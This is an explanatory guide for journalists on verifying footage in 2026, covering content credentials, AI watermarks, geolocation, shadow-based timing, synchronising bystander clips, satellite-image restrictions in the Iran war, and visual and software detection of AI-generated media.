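2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the content and adds this to the statements. A hash is a number of fixed length computed from the file's data. With a common method, SHA-256, it has 256 binary digits, and changing a single pixel changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
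3. It ties the statements together in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

Unlike these hashes, the fingerprints used in reverse image search are meant to stay nearly the same when someone edits a picture.

The signed package, called a manifest, usually travels inside the file. With it comes a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the public key. Web browsers check the identity of websites in the same way. The reader's software then makes two calculations:

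hash of the received content = hash in the manifest

Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true

It should also check that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, was in date at signing, and has not been revoked.

Suppose a camera signs a video of a bridge and somebody later adds smoke to it. The altered video no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so the first check fails. The forger could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match. The forger could also re-sign the manifest with another key. The hash and signature checks would then pass, but the certificate would no longer lead back to the camera maker.

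Honest edits also change the hash, so an editing program that supports the standard writes a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". Readers can then trace the file back through its edits.

### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed specific statements about the content, and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. C2PA says that credentials do not show whether those statements are true. A camera that supports credentials will sign its recording of a staged scene or of a fake video playing on a screen. The same limit applies to any signed record, including a log of an AI agent's actions.

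Credentials could still help a lot against miscaptioned footage. If the man who filmed the Tianjin explosion had used a camera that signed the date and place, and that record had stayed with the clip, anyone could have seen in 2026 that it didn't show Tel Aviv.

That depends on the date and place being secure, and Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that they sometimes aren't. The researchers object to how the standard uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the signed part of a photograph because the standard lets people remove such details for privacy. When the researchers changed the coordinates, a checking program displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without the software detecting the change.

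Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking program still marked the signature as valid while a second program marked it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

Credentials can also go out of date. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. Under C2PA, a timestamp from a trusted authority keeps a manifest valid after its certificate expires, but somebody has to add it before then.

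Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, are more hopeful, but they don't think an ordinary offline camera can give high-confidence results without secure hardware inside it. A newsroom would be taking a risk if it published a video because its credential was valid. If it instead used the signed location as a lead and compared the scene with satellite images, it would probably catch a false location.

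### When there is no credential

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of technology and law, describes a Content Credentials manifest as evidence of a file's provenance, but says a missing manifest isn't evidence either way. Screenshots and most uploads remove the manifest, and most people's cameras never create one.

How strongly a missing credential suggests a fake depends on how many genuine clips carry one. If no fake carries a valid camera credential and 2% of genuine eyewitness clips do, a missing credential is only 1.02 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine clip (a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 98). If 98% of genuine clips carried one, the ratio would be 50 (100 ÷ 2). *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) likewise says that treating missing metadata as suspicious only works if people apply the tools to everything, real or synthetic. Until then, a newsroom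 that required credentials would mostly turn away witnesses with ordinary phones.

### Who uses them in 2026

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Young and colleagues also list the Nikon Z6 III, two Canon models and Google's Pixel 10. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google began with photographs on the Pixel 10 and was extending Content Credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

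The BBC helped to found the standard, and the Associated Press belongs to the coalition. Using credentials is voluntary, though, so membership alone doesn't show how much of its footage an organisation signs. A newsroom has its own reason to sign, because a signature helps readers tell its videos from imitations carrying its logo.

Content Credentials are most likely to fail at the platforms where videos are posted. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which was in a description they had to click to open and did not mention AI.

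Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, then worked out which data each platform seemed to be reading (IPTC, 2026). Meta's generator uses an unsigned metadata field that IPTC defines, while Google and OpenAI use C2PA manifests.

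| Platform | AI-made files labelled, March 2026 | What the platform appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's C2PA data, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's files, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The IPTC field, but not C2PA |

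LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score, but LinkedIn missed Meta's files and Pinterest missed Google's, so whether a file got a label depended partly on which generator made it. These were also easy cases, since nobody had tried to hide anything. And a label is less useful to an investigator than the credential itself, because a platform can read the data on upload, show a label and then discard the data.

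California law may change this. According to Young and colleagues, it will require large platforms from January 2027 to detect provenance data and, where technically feasible, to keep it and let users inspect it. From 2028, camera makers must offer buyers in the state a provenance option. The Microsoft researchers worry that because the law covers any data in a widely adopted format, platforms might display unsigned Exif fields, which anyone can edit, next to signed credentials.

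### How a hidden watermark works

A watermark is a signal embedded in the pictures or sound, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, says its SynthID watermark is present in every frame of a marked video.

A simplified scheme shows how software can easily find a mark too faint to see. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The generator follows a secret pattern, adding 1 to the brightness of half the pixels and subtracting 1 from the rest. The detector, which knows the pattern, adds up the brightness of the half that the pattern raises and subtracts the total for the half that it lowers.

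In an unmarked picture the two halves nearly cancel out. If pixel brightness typically varies by about 50 and the pixels are independent, the chance difference is around 50 × √1,000,000, or 50,000. The watermark shifts the result by 1,000,000, 20 times as much. If only a quarter of the picture survives cropping, and the detector can still line up the pattern, the shift is 250,000 against a chance difference of 25,000, or 10 times as much. Cropping and compressing the picture weaken the signal gradually. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads a faint signal through the content.

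People can also remove watermarks deliberately, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to succeed even against the best ones.

### Who can read the marks

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, after more than a year of access for selected testers only, including journalists. The detector reportedly recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), and Apple is reportedly to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The site limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks, so a newsroom can't run all its incoming footage through it. It also keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, which matters to editors handling confidential material.

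A company on the list doesn't necessarily put the mark on all its output. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images in May and for audio in July. OpenAI's own checking tool doesn't accept video, and EBU (2026) describes journalists trying screenshots from suspected OpenAI videos instead. Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each have their own watermark and checker. An investigator may need to try several sites, and a model running on somebody's own computer may leave no mark for any of them to detect.

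New laws in California and the European Union are pushing companies to provide detection tools. When the rules took effect in August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies that make AI content. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator.

The tool that reads the mark can also introduce mistakes. Many people check for SynthID by asking Google's chatbot, Gemini, but Lead Stories found that it mixed up results for different files within one conversation. Google said in July 2026 that it had fixed the fault. Gemini also recognises only Google's marks, so it can miss an OpenAI image that the public detector would catch.

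### Why a positive result is worth more

In Google DeepMind's published tests of one version of the image watermark, the detector found 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging alterations tested, at a setting that falsely flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. Suppose it performs equally well in a newsroom, and 40% of the AI-made images arriving there carry the mark. It will then flag about 40% of AI-made images and 0.1% of genuine ones, so an AI-made image is about 400 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. A genuine image is only about 1.7 times as likely to go unflagged as an AI-made one (99.9 ÷ 60).

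If a quarter of incoming images are AI-made, a positive result raises the probability that an image is AI-made from 25% to over 99%, and a negative result lowers it to about 17%. Better detection of marks would barely lower the 17%, because most of the AI-made images that are missed never had a mark.

Google's guidance is inconsistent about what a missing watermark means. The detector's website says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a Google help page for Gemini, says that a missing watermark means Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but says further down that repeated alterations can make the watermark undetectable. The website's wording is safer to follow.

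A positive result means only that an AI tool made or edited at least part of the file, so a genuine picture that a photographer tidied up with AI could also test positive. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone adds misleading signals to make authentic material look synthetic. A politician could then dismiss a real photograph by pointing to its watermark.

Some of this uncertainty goes away when a file has both a watermark and a credential. The credential can name the program and the date, while the watermark is more likely to survive sharing. Young and colleagues recommend linking them by putting an identification number in the watermark, which software can use to fetch a stored copy of the lost manifest. The two can also conflict, for instance when a file has a camera's credential and an AI watermark. An investigator then has to find out whether someone edited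 the picture after taking it or whether one of the signals is false.

### The satellite image of the Bahrain base

The altered satellite image of the US naval base in Bahrain shows how fact-checkers can combine a watermark reading with a source picture. The *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, posted it on X at the start of March 2026 as the "after" image in a before-and-after pair. BBC Verify treats the post as a claim about the Bahrain base, but the post's caption described an American radar in Qatar. *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), a fact check by the German broadcaster DW, reported that the post had over 950,000 views.

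Fact-checkers at the Australian news agency AAP got the same SynthID result as BBC Verify. According to *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), the result referred to "all or part" of the image, so it didn't show which part was false. Someone might have used AI only to sharpen a genuine satellite picture of damage.

DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth capture of the base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, which disproved the caption's location without any test for AI. BBC Verify had matched three vehicles between the pictures. That match might not convince everyone on its own, since vehicles sometimes stand unused for a year. But AAP also noticed extra buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" picture, and genuine satellite images taken after the Iranian attack showed damage that differed in detail.

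Fact-checkers don't always find a source picture. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared another viral image with satellite views of several American bases in Kuwait, and the buildings matched none of them. The image also carried a SynthID watermark. Without an original for comparison, the watermark was more important evidence, and the failure to find a matching base supported it.

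Genuine pictures of the Bahrain base showed damage to the same white dome that appeared in the fake. Two ballistic missiles had also struck Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar where people sharing the images said the radar was. Establishing what had happened to the radar in Qatar therefore required evidence from Al Udeid, not just proof that the picture was fake.

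## Establishing where and when it was filmed

Even when investigators can't find an older copy or useful metadata, the clip itself usually shows something of its surroundings, the weather and the light. They use those details to work out where it was filmed (geolocation) and when (chronolocation). They usually start with the place, because several ways of dating a clip depend on knowing where the camera stood and which way it pointed.

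### Narrowing down the place

Investigators first list everything in the footage that differs from one place to another. Writing on shops, road signs or number plates is the most useful. If there is none, they look at the shape of the hills, the design of the street lights, or which side of the road people drive on. Parked cars and market stalls come last because they may soon be gone.

Once these clues have narrowed the region, the investigator looks for particular sites. Bellingcat gives an example from September 2016, when police arrested a man suspected of bombings in New York and New Jersey. Reports put the arrest in Linden, New Jersey, but the exact address wasn't clear. A photograph of the scene showed a junction with Highway 619 and part of an advertisement, with the digits 8211 and the word endings "-ARS" and "-ODY". A search for a Linden phone number containing 8211 brought up Fernando's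 Auto Sales & Body Work, at 512 East Elizabeth Avenue. That explained the word endings ("cars" and "body"), and the address on Google Street View looked like the photograph.

A local driver had also filmed the arrest. Twenty-six seconds into the video, the car passes a sign for Bower Street, which crosses East Elizabeth Avenue near the garage. The weather was overcast and damp in both the video and two photographs of the scene. Bellingcat says the whole process shouldn't take much longer than five minutes for someone who knows what to look for.

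Many clips contain no writing. Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute, recommends a Bellingcat tool that searches OpenStreetMap for combinations of features, such as a church, a bridge and a petrol station near one another. Volunteers make the map, so the tool can find only what they have added. Some reporters also ask AI models to suggest locations, which they then have to check like any others.

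### Matching independent features

A candidate site needs to match the clip on several features, preferably independent ones. Suppose a city has 2,000 road junctions and the clip shows a sharp bend, a water tower and a footbridge. If each feature occurs at one junction in 20, independently of the others, all three occur together at one junction in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). The city should then contain 0.25 accidental matches on average. That is still too many to be confident of the location, but a fourth feature, equally rare and independent, reduces the number to about 0.01.

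If the three features are instead the canopy, pumps and price board of a petrol station, they come as a set, so one junction in 20 has all of them. The city then has 100 matching junctions, as many as if only one of the features had been checked.

One mismatch in a permanent feature can outweigh several matches. If a building in the video has more floors than it does in the satellite image, the site is ruled out unless a floor was added after the image was taken. Google Earth Pro keeps older satellite images, so an investigator can check what stood there when the video was filmed.

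Location alone can refute a caption. Thai PBS's *Russia-Ukraine war footage distorted as recent Iranian strikes* covers footage that people shared as attacks on refineries in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The fire was in Primorsk, Russia, so the caption was false regardless of the date.

### Fixing the camera position

The investigator next works out where the person filming stood. One way is to find two fixed objects that line up in the frame, such as a lamp post directly in front of the corner of a distant building. On a satellite image, a straight line drawn through both objects also passes through the camera's position. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. That point should be somewhere a person could stand, such as a pavement or a balcony. If it isn't, at least one of the matches is probably wrong.

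When footage shows a distant fire, verifiers also have to locate the fire itself. One clip gives only a line of sight, and the fire could be anywhere along it. A second clip from a different position gives another line, which crosses the first at the fire. An error of 2 degrees shifts a line by about 105 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres, so a verifier could confuse neighbouring warehouses but not depots on opposite sides of a city.

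### Having someone else repeat the match

Someone who has spent an hour looking for a street wants to find it, so newsrooms ask a colleague to match the video to the location again. Organisations also check each other's work. After Israel attacked Iran's South Pars gas field on 18 March 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) further analysed videos that the volunteer group GeoConfirmed had already located. Human Rights Watch also confirmed the location that the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh had posted on X for a video filmed from a vehicle on Highway 96.

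Repeating the geolocation is a better test if the second person receives the clip without the proposed location. Someone who first sees two pictures side by side, with coloured boxes around the matching roofs, is likely to agree that they match. Even a perfect repeat confirms only that the scene looks like that place, not that the footage is genuine, since an AI generator can imitate a real street.

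### The Tehran oil depot fires

On Saturday 7 March 2026, strikes hit four oil storage sites in and around Tehran. A video on social media appeared to show one of them, the Aqdasieh depot, in flames. The news agency Reuters confirmed that the location was Tehran by matching the road layout, utility poles and trees to satellite images and file pictures. The verification note it supplied with the footage is included in the picture caption in Proini News' *Fire burns and smoke rises from Aqdasieh Oil Depot in Tehran*.

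The choice of features makes sense for a fire because the road keeps its shape even if smoke hides the skyline or an explosion flattens the tanks. A satellite image is a good reference for the layout of a road, but a thin utility pole is much easier to recognise in a photograph taken from the ground.

The magazine New Lines, which investigated the smoke from all four sites, also geolocated footage from social media. Its reporters marked the cameras' views on satellite images, as in the line-drawing method, and modelled where the wind had carried the smoke.

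Reuters was less sure about the date. It could not verify when the video was filmed, but found no version online from before 8 March. It also cited an Israeli military statement about strikes on fuel storage facilities in Tehran. Satellite images that Human Rights Watch (2026) published are stronger evidence, because they show large plumes of smoke rising from Aqdasieh and two of the other depots on 9 March. Together, these findings make the first days of March by far the most likely date, unless the depot had also burned earlier and nobody had posted the footage until March.

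People later reused footage of the depot strikes with a false date. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, examined a video that X users were sharing as footage of a new attack during the ceasefire between the United States and Iran. A reverse image search found the same footage between 0:49 and 1:23 of a video that the Indian outlet NDTV Profit had posted on YouTube on 8 March.

### Dating a clip by what it shows

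If no older copy turns up, investigators look for details in the footage that limit when it could have been filmed. They can compare the sky, the wet or dry ground and the direction of drifting smoke with records from the nearest weather station. A match is stronger evidence when the weather was unusual. If it rained on the claimed day but on only 10% of the other days that month, a rain-soaked street is ten times as likely if the claimed date is right as it is on a random other day. If 95% of days are sunny, a sunny street hardly favours the claimed date.

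Trees can help narrow down the season. A row of bare plane trees would be out of place in Tehran in July, though a few bare trees may be dead. Building work can narrow the date further. If satellite images show only foundations in May and a finished roof in October, a clip of the half-built walls was filmed between those months. A dated sign, such as a concert poster, usually gives only the earliest possible date, because posters often stay up after the event.

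Investigators then look for the period that fits every clue. A half-built wall might narrow the date to five months, leaves on the trees might rule out one of those, and a thunderstorm might narrow the rest to four days. The clip could still come from a year whose images nobody has checked.

### Calculating the time from a shadow

In sunshine, a shadow can give the time of day. The sun's elevation is its angle above the horizon, and an upright object on level ground is enough to measure it:

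tan(elevation) = height of the object ÷ length of its shadow

The elevation also depends on the place, the date and the time:

sin(elevation) = sin(lat) × sin(decl) + cos(lat) × cos(decl) × cos(hour angle)

- *Lat* is the latitude of the place.
- *Decl* is the sun's declination, the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that date. It is 23.4° in late June, 0° at the equinoxes and −23.4° in late December.
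- The *hour angle* is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees. The earth turns 15° an hour, so two hours make 30°.

Suppose a caption says that a clip shows Tehran in late June. Tehran's latitude is 35.7° N. A lamp post in the clip casts a shadow 0.7 times as long as the post is high, so tan(elevation) is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, and the sun stands at 55°. Rearranging the second equation gives the hour angle:

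cos(hour angle) = (sin 55° − sin 35.7° × sin 23.4°) ÷ (cos 35.7° × cos 23.4°)

cos(hour angle) = (0.819 − 0.232) ÷ 0.745 = 0.788

The hour angle is therefore 38°, or 2 hours 32 minutes. The sun is at this height once before solar noon and once after it. Solar noon in Tehran comes at about 12:07 p.m. in late June, so the time was either about 9:35 a.m. or about 2:39 p.m. The investigator can tell which from the direction of the shadow, since shadows point roughly west in the morning and roughly east in the afternoon. Once the street has been geolocated, the investigator can read that direction from the map.

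Shadows are hard to measure in a video because a shadow pointing towards the camera looks shorter than it is, and the ground may slope. With the sun at 55°, ground that falls away at 5° makes the shadow about 7% longer. If the true ratio of shadow length to object height is 10% lower than measured, at 0.63, the time from solar noon is 2 hours 18 minutes. If it is 10% higher, at 0.77, the time is 2 hours 45 minutes. Either error changes the estimated time by about a quarter of an hour.

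Shadow length gives a less precise time around midday, when the sun's height hardly changes. On the same June day, a shadow-to-height ratio of 0.24 corresponds to 26 minutes from solar noon, but with a 10% measuring error the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 38 minutes. Shadow direction works better then, because it changes by about 11° every ten minutes.

Shadows can also exclude dates. In late December the sun in Tehran never rises above 31° (90° − 35.7° − 23.4° = 30.9°), so the shortest shadow of the day is about 1.7 times the height of the post. No plausible measuring error could explain the difference between 0.7 and 1.7. The sun reaches 55° there only between about 22 March and 21 September. On 7 March, the day of the depot strikes, it got no higher than about 49° and the shortest shadow was 0.87 times the object's height, so a clip with the June shadow could not have come from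 that day either.

Picking the right date from those that remain is harder. The sun follows almost the same path in late May as in mid-July, so reporters can't use shadows to tell the two apart. They rarely solve the equations themselves, but they can enter a place and date into SunCalc, a free website that Poynter recommends, and compare the sun's position on the map with the shadows in the clip.

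### Synchronising clips from several angles

Settling a dispute over who moved first requires timing more precise than a quarter of an hour. In Minneapolis, federal agents shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January 2026 and Alex Pretti on 24 January. Bystanders filmed both shootings, and the dispute with federal officials depended on what happened in a few seconds of each. Journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune put clips from different phones on a common timeline.

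According to Poynter, the newspaper's video journalist Amanda Anderson arranged the incoming clips in an editing program and lined them up by sound. A gunshot makes a sharp spike in the waveform, the graph of a recording's loudness over time. If the first shot comes 41.2 seconds into one clip and 12.7 seconds into another, the second clip started 28.5 seconds after the first. Something that happens 10 seconds into the second clip therefore belongs at 38.5 seconds in the first.

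A second shared event, such as a person falling, is a useful check on the result. If it gives a difference of 31 seconds instead of 28.5, someone may have cut one of the clips or changed its speed.

Editors who synchronize videos by their gunfire can match the wrong shots. ABC News commissioned a forensic audio analysis of the Pretti videos that found 10 shots in less than five seconds, according to Good Morning America. The average gap between shots was less than 0.56 seconds, so an editor who mistook the second shot for the first could misalign the videos by half a second. Comparing the whole pattern of gaps makes this mistake less likely.

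The New York Times used patterns of gunfire to line up more than 30 videos, covering over ten minutes, from the 2017 mass shooting at a music festival in Las Vegas. Malachy Browne, whose team did the work, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that each of the 12 bursts had its own "fingerprint", made up of its length, its rate of fire and the pauses in and after it.

Distance also matters, because sound travels at about 340 metres a second. A phone 100 metres from a gun records the shot about 0.3 seconds late, or about nine frames at 30 frames a second. Light arrives almost at once, so a visible event is a better marker when the cameras are far apart.

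The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Video shows agent disarming Pretti right before shots fired* (2026) shows what the extra angles add. In one video, the camera drops towards the ground as an agent reaches a bystander in a brown jacket, but a second video shows the agent shoving that person. A video from across the street shows an agent in a gray jacket coming out of the struggle with a gun in his hand just before the first shot. From the other side, a woman in a pink jacket filmed an agent in a black hat drawing a handgun behind Pretti, also before the first shot.

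Both videos contain that shot, so they can be viewed together. They show that one agent had come away with a gun and another had drawn his own before anyone fired. The Department of Homeland Security had said that Pretti approached officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. The videos show him holding a phone, and he does not appear to have brandished a weapon. On the day of the shooting, the Star Tribune wrote that it was unclear whose gun the agent in gray had, though it resembled the one the department said it had recovered.

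The Wall Street Journal built its own timeline of the same shooting. In Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal unmasked the official narrative*, Brenna Smith of the Journal's visual investigations team explains that one colleague synchronised the footage while another searched police scanner recordings to narrow down the timing. For the first couple of hours, the available footage mostly showed officers' backs. Then the video by the woman in pink appeared, which showed the shooting directly. A reconstruction published before then would have had to leave much of what happened unresolved.

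Synchronising clips gives the order of events but not the actual time they happened. For that, at least one clip has to show something with a known time or match a record that has one. In the Good case, the Minnesota Star Tribune's *How a 40-second encounter led an ICE agent to shoot and kill* (2026) mentions a Signal message, timestamped 9:37 a.m., saying that an observer had been shot. If the phone's clock was right, the shooting happened no later than 9:37.

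Footage from two useful angles can still leave a question open. President Trump said that Good "ran over" Jonathan Ross, the immigration agent who shot her. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Bystander videos contradict Trump claim that Good ‘ran over’ ICE agent* (2026) compared a close-range video with one taken from down the street. Ross seems to step back as the car advances in the close-range video, but the car seems to push him in the other. He doesn't fall in either, so the videos contradict the president's account. In a fuller reconstruction three days later, the newspaper still could not determine whether Ross had stepped back, been pushed, or both.

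The journalists also debated whether they could report that Ross had left the scene. Poynter says they could track him by his haircut from one video to the next but lost sight of him for a few frames between clips. In the published reconstruction, they said only that agents drove off in the vehicle Ross had arrived in, and that it wasn't clear whether he was with them.

### Limits on satellite images of the Iran war

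Geolocation and dating rely heavily on commercial satellite images, which companies began to withhold during the Iran war. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the earth's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the dates of the company's first restrictions. Two other reports cover the later changes. *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) appeared on the Israeli site 7 Kanal, and *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises reporting by the New York Times.

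| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet holds back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days |
| 9 or 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and adds all of Iran |
| 4 April | Planet stops releasing images of the region indefinitely, going back to 8 March, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | Planet reopens access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March |
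| November | The New York Times reports new US government pressure on satellite companies to withhold high-resolution images |

Sources disagree on the date of the 14-day delay. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's note to customers to 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March. As late as 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that commercial companies were restricting images of the Middle East.

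In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily. The stated reason was that Iran could use them to target American and allied forces. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran has other suppliers. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay but thought two weeks would be enough to deal with the targeting problem. He suspected the longer hold was due to embarrassment over what the images had revealed.

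The restrictions probably hindered dating more than geolocation. Images from before the war, which Planet's hold did not cover, still show the bend in a road and the buildings around it. But an investigator needs new images to show that a building was standing on Monday and in ruins on Wednesday. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the gap came in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened.

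The strike on the school in Minab happened on 28 February, six days before the first hold. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how, in the following days, news organisations used satellite images and videos to investigate who was responsible. Strick said Planet's images were central to documenting the damage at a site nobody could visit. If the strike had happened in April, reporters would have had to ask Planet for an exception or find images elsewhere.

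Many did look elsewhere. Airbus, the French supplier, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for one high-resolution image. Images from the European Copernicus satellites are free but much less sharp. The Sentinel-2 cameras record 10 metres of ground per pixel at best, so a building 20 metres wide covers about two pixels. That is sharp enough to show a burning oil depot but not a hole in a roof. Bellingcat turned to Copernicus radar data, which can reveal changes in buildings through cloud and smoke.

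The Washington Post used satellite pictures that Iran had released of more than a hundred strikes on sites controlled by the United States and its partners. Iran had an obvious interest in making the damage look bad, so the reporters checked the pictures against other sources. They laid them over the last high-resolution Planet images they could get, to see whether the undamaged surroundings matched, and compared them with newer, blurrier Copernicus images. They concluded that the Iranian pictures appeared genuine. The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Ten of the structures were missing from Iran's pictures, and the reporters found them in older Planet images. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said access to Planet's newer images would have allowed more precision and full confidence in the result.

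Satellite images are hard for people on the ground to tamper with, but this episode shows that a government fighting in the war can still restrict who sees them. American law lets the government order companies to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used that power, according to CJR, and in this case it restricted access through a request instead.

A shortage of genuine images also makes fake ones harder to check. DW easily exposed a supposed satellite picture of burning oil fields in Qatar because it still had the logo of Google's Gemini in one corner. A fake made from a genuine older image, without a logo, could match every road and building in archived images. To find out whether its smoke and craters were real, an investigator would need another image taken after the alleged attack.

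## Looking for signs of AI generation, by eye and by software

A newly generated clip has no earlier copy to find. Its file may carry no watermark, and the street it shows may match a real one on the map. So investigators also look for visual mistakes that a camera wouldn't make, and many run the clip through detection software. Both methods worked better on the fakes of a few years ago than on those of 2026.

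### Mistakes a camera wouldn't make

A camera records objects that exist, so a van that passes behind a tree is the same van when it reappears. A video generator produces pictures that resemble its training videos, usually without keeping a separate record of what is in the scene, so the van may reappear longer or with different windows.

Investigators look for objects that change in this way, particularly in the background, where the clip's maker was less likely to notice. They also look for movement that breaks the laws of physics, such as a crowd whose feet slide over the ground. Signs and uniforms are worth enlarging, because generators used to fill them with shapes that only resembled letters. Popular Science's *How to spot an AI-generated video* points out that a clip of a running astronaut, made with a generator from Runway, had messy hands, smudged text and a background where much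 of the physics was wrong.

Length can be a clue too. Google's Veo 3 generator made eight-second clips when it came out in 2025, so it was unlikely to have made an unbroken one-minute shot.

The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes a video from a Facebook page called Real Talk Hub that shows police officers. A sheet of paper on a clipboard moves unrealistically, and the officers' vests differ from those in verified photographs of the Australian Federal Police. The vests are better evidence because anyone can compare them with the photographs. Whether the paper moves unrealistically is a matter of judgement, and newer generators may render such movement correctly.

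### Why the signs lose value

Earlier generators gave people extra fingers and odd teeth. Fast Company Middle East reports that these flaws are disappearing and that OpenAI's Sora 2 sped up the change. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, says in BusinessGhana's *The number one sign you're watching an AI video* that leading generators still produce small inconsistencies, "but it's not six fingers or garbled text". Unnaturally smooth skin is one of them.

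Larger models trained on more video have made movement and lettering more accurate, and people who make fakes can avoid whatever is still difficult. DW notes that fake newscasts are hard to spot because a static studio leaves few chances for errors in hands or backgrounds. Makers of fakes can also easily get around the length limit by using the last frame of one clip as the starting picture for the next, or by cutting between short shots as a news report does. Many genuine phone videos are also only a few seconds long. Someone who generates the same scene ten times can post the version with the fewest mistakes.

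Viewers are more likely to miss the remaining flaws in a fake video when it is blurry, so a blurry clip needs a closer look. But Matthew Stamm, who runs a multimedia security laboratory at Drexel University, said in the same article that low quality doesn't mean a video is fake.

As a flaw becomes rarer in fakes, its absence loses value as evidence before its presence does. Suppose garbled writing once appeared in 60% of fakes and in 1% of genuine clips, where compression had smeared the lettering. Garbled writing was then 60 times as likely in a fake as in a genuine clip, and clean writing was about 2.5 times as likely in a genuine clip as in a fake (99 ÷ 40). If better generators cut the 60% to 5%, garbled writing is still five times as likely in a fake, but clean writing is only 1.04 times as likely in a genuine clip (99 ÷ 95), so it is almost no evidence that a clip is genuine.

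GIJN warns that a journalist who learned the signs of AI generation in 2023 may declare an obvious AI video authentic because it passes outdated tests.

Deepfakes Tracker's *Deepfakes Spotter* advises people to look for at least four inconsistencies, since no single clue proves a fake. This helps keep them from calling a video fake because of one odd-looking hand. But the clues have to be independent, like the landmarks used to match a location, because heavy compression alone can smear lettering, smooth skin and blur fingers in a genuine video.

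Teaching people the signs helps somewhat. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested short lessons on 1,200 Americans and found that the lessons improved their ability to tell fake pictures from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in the real ones. For manipulated media more generally, *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which brief training or feedback brought only modest gains. Lessons that teach particular flaws also have to be rewritten when the generators change.

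### How a detector learns

Most detectors are neural networks, and their developers train them in roughly these steps:

1. They collect thousands of videos and label each one real or fake.
2. The network gives each video a score between 0 (real) and 1 (fake).
3. A formula turns each score into a penalty, which is large when the network was confident and wrong.
4. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats the process many times.
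5. The developers choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the detector flags a video.

A common penalty uses the natural logarithm:

penalty for a fake = −ln(score)

penalty for a real video = −ln(1 − score)

A fake that scores 0.9 costs the network 0.11, and a fake that scores 0.1 costs it 2.30.

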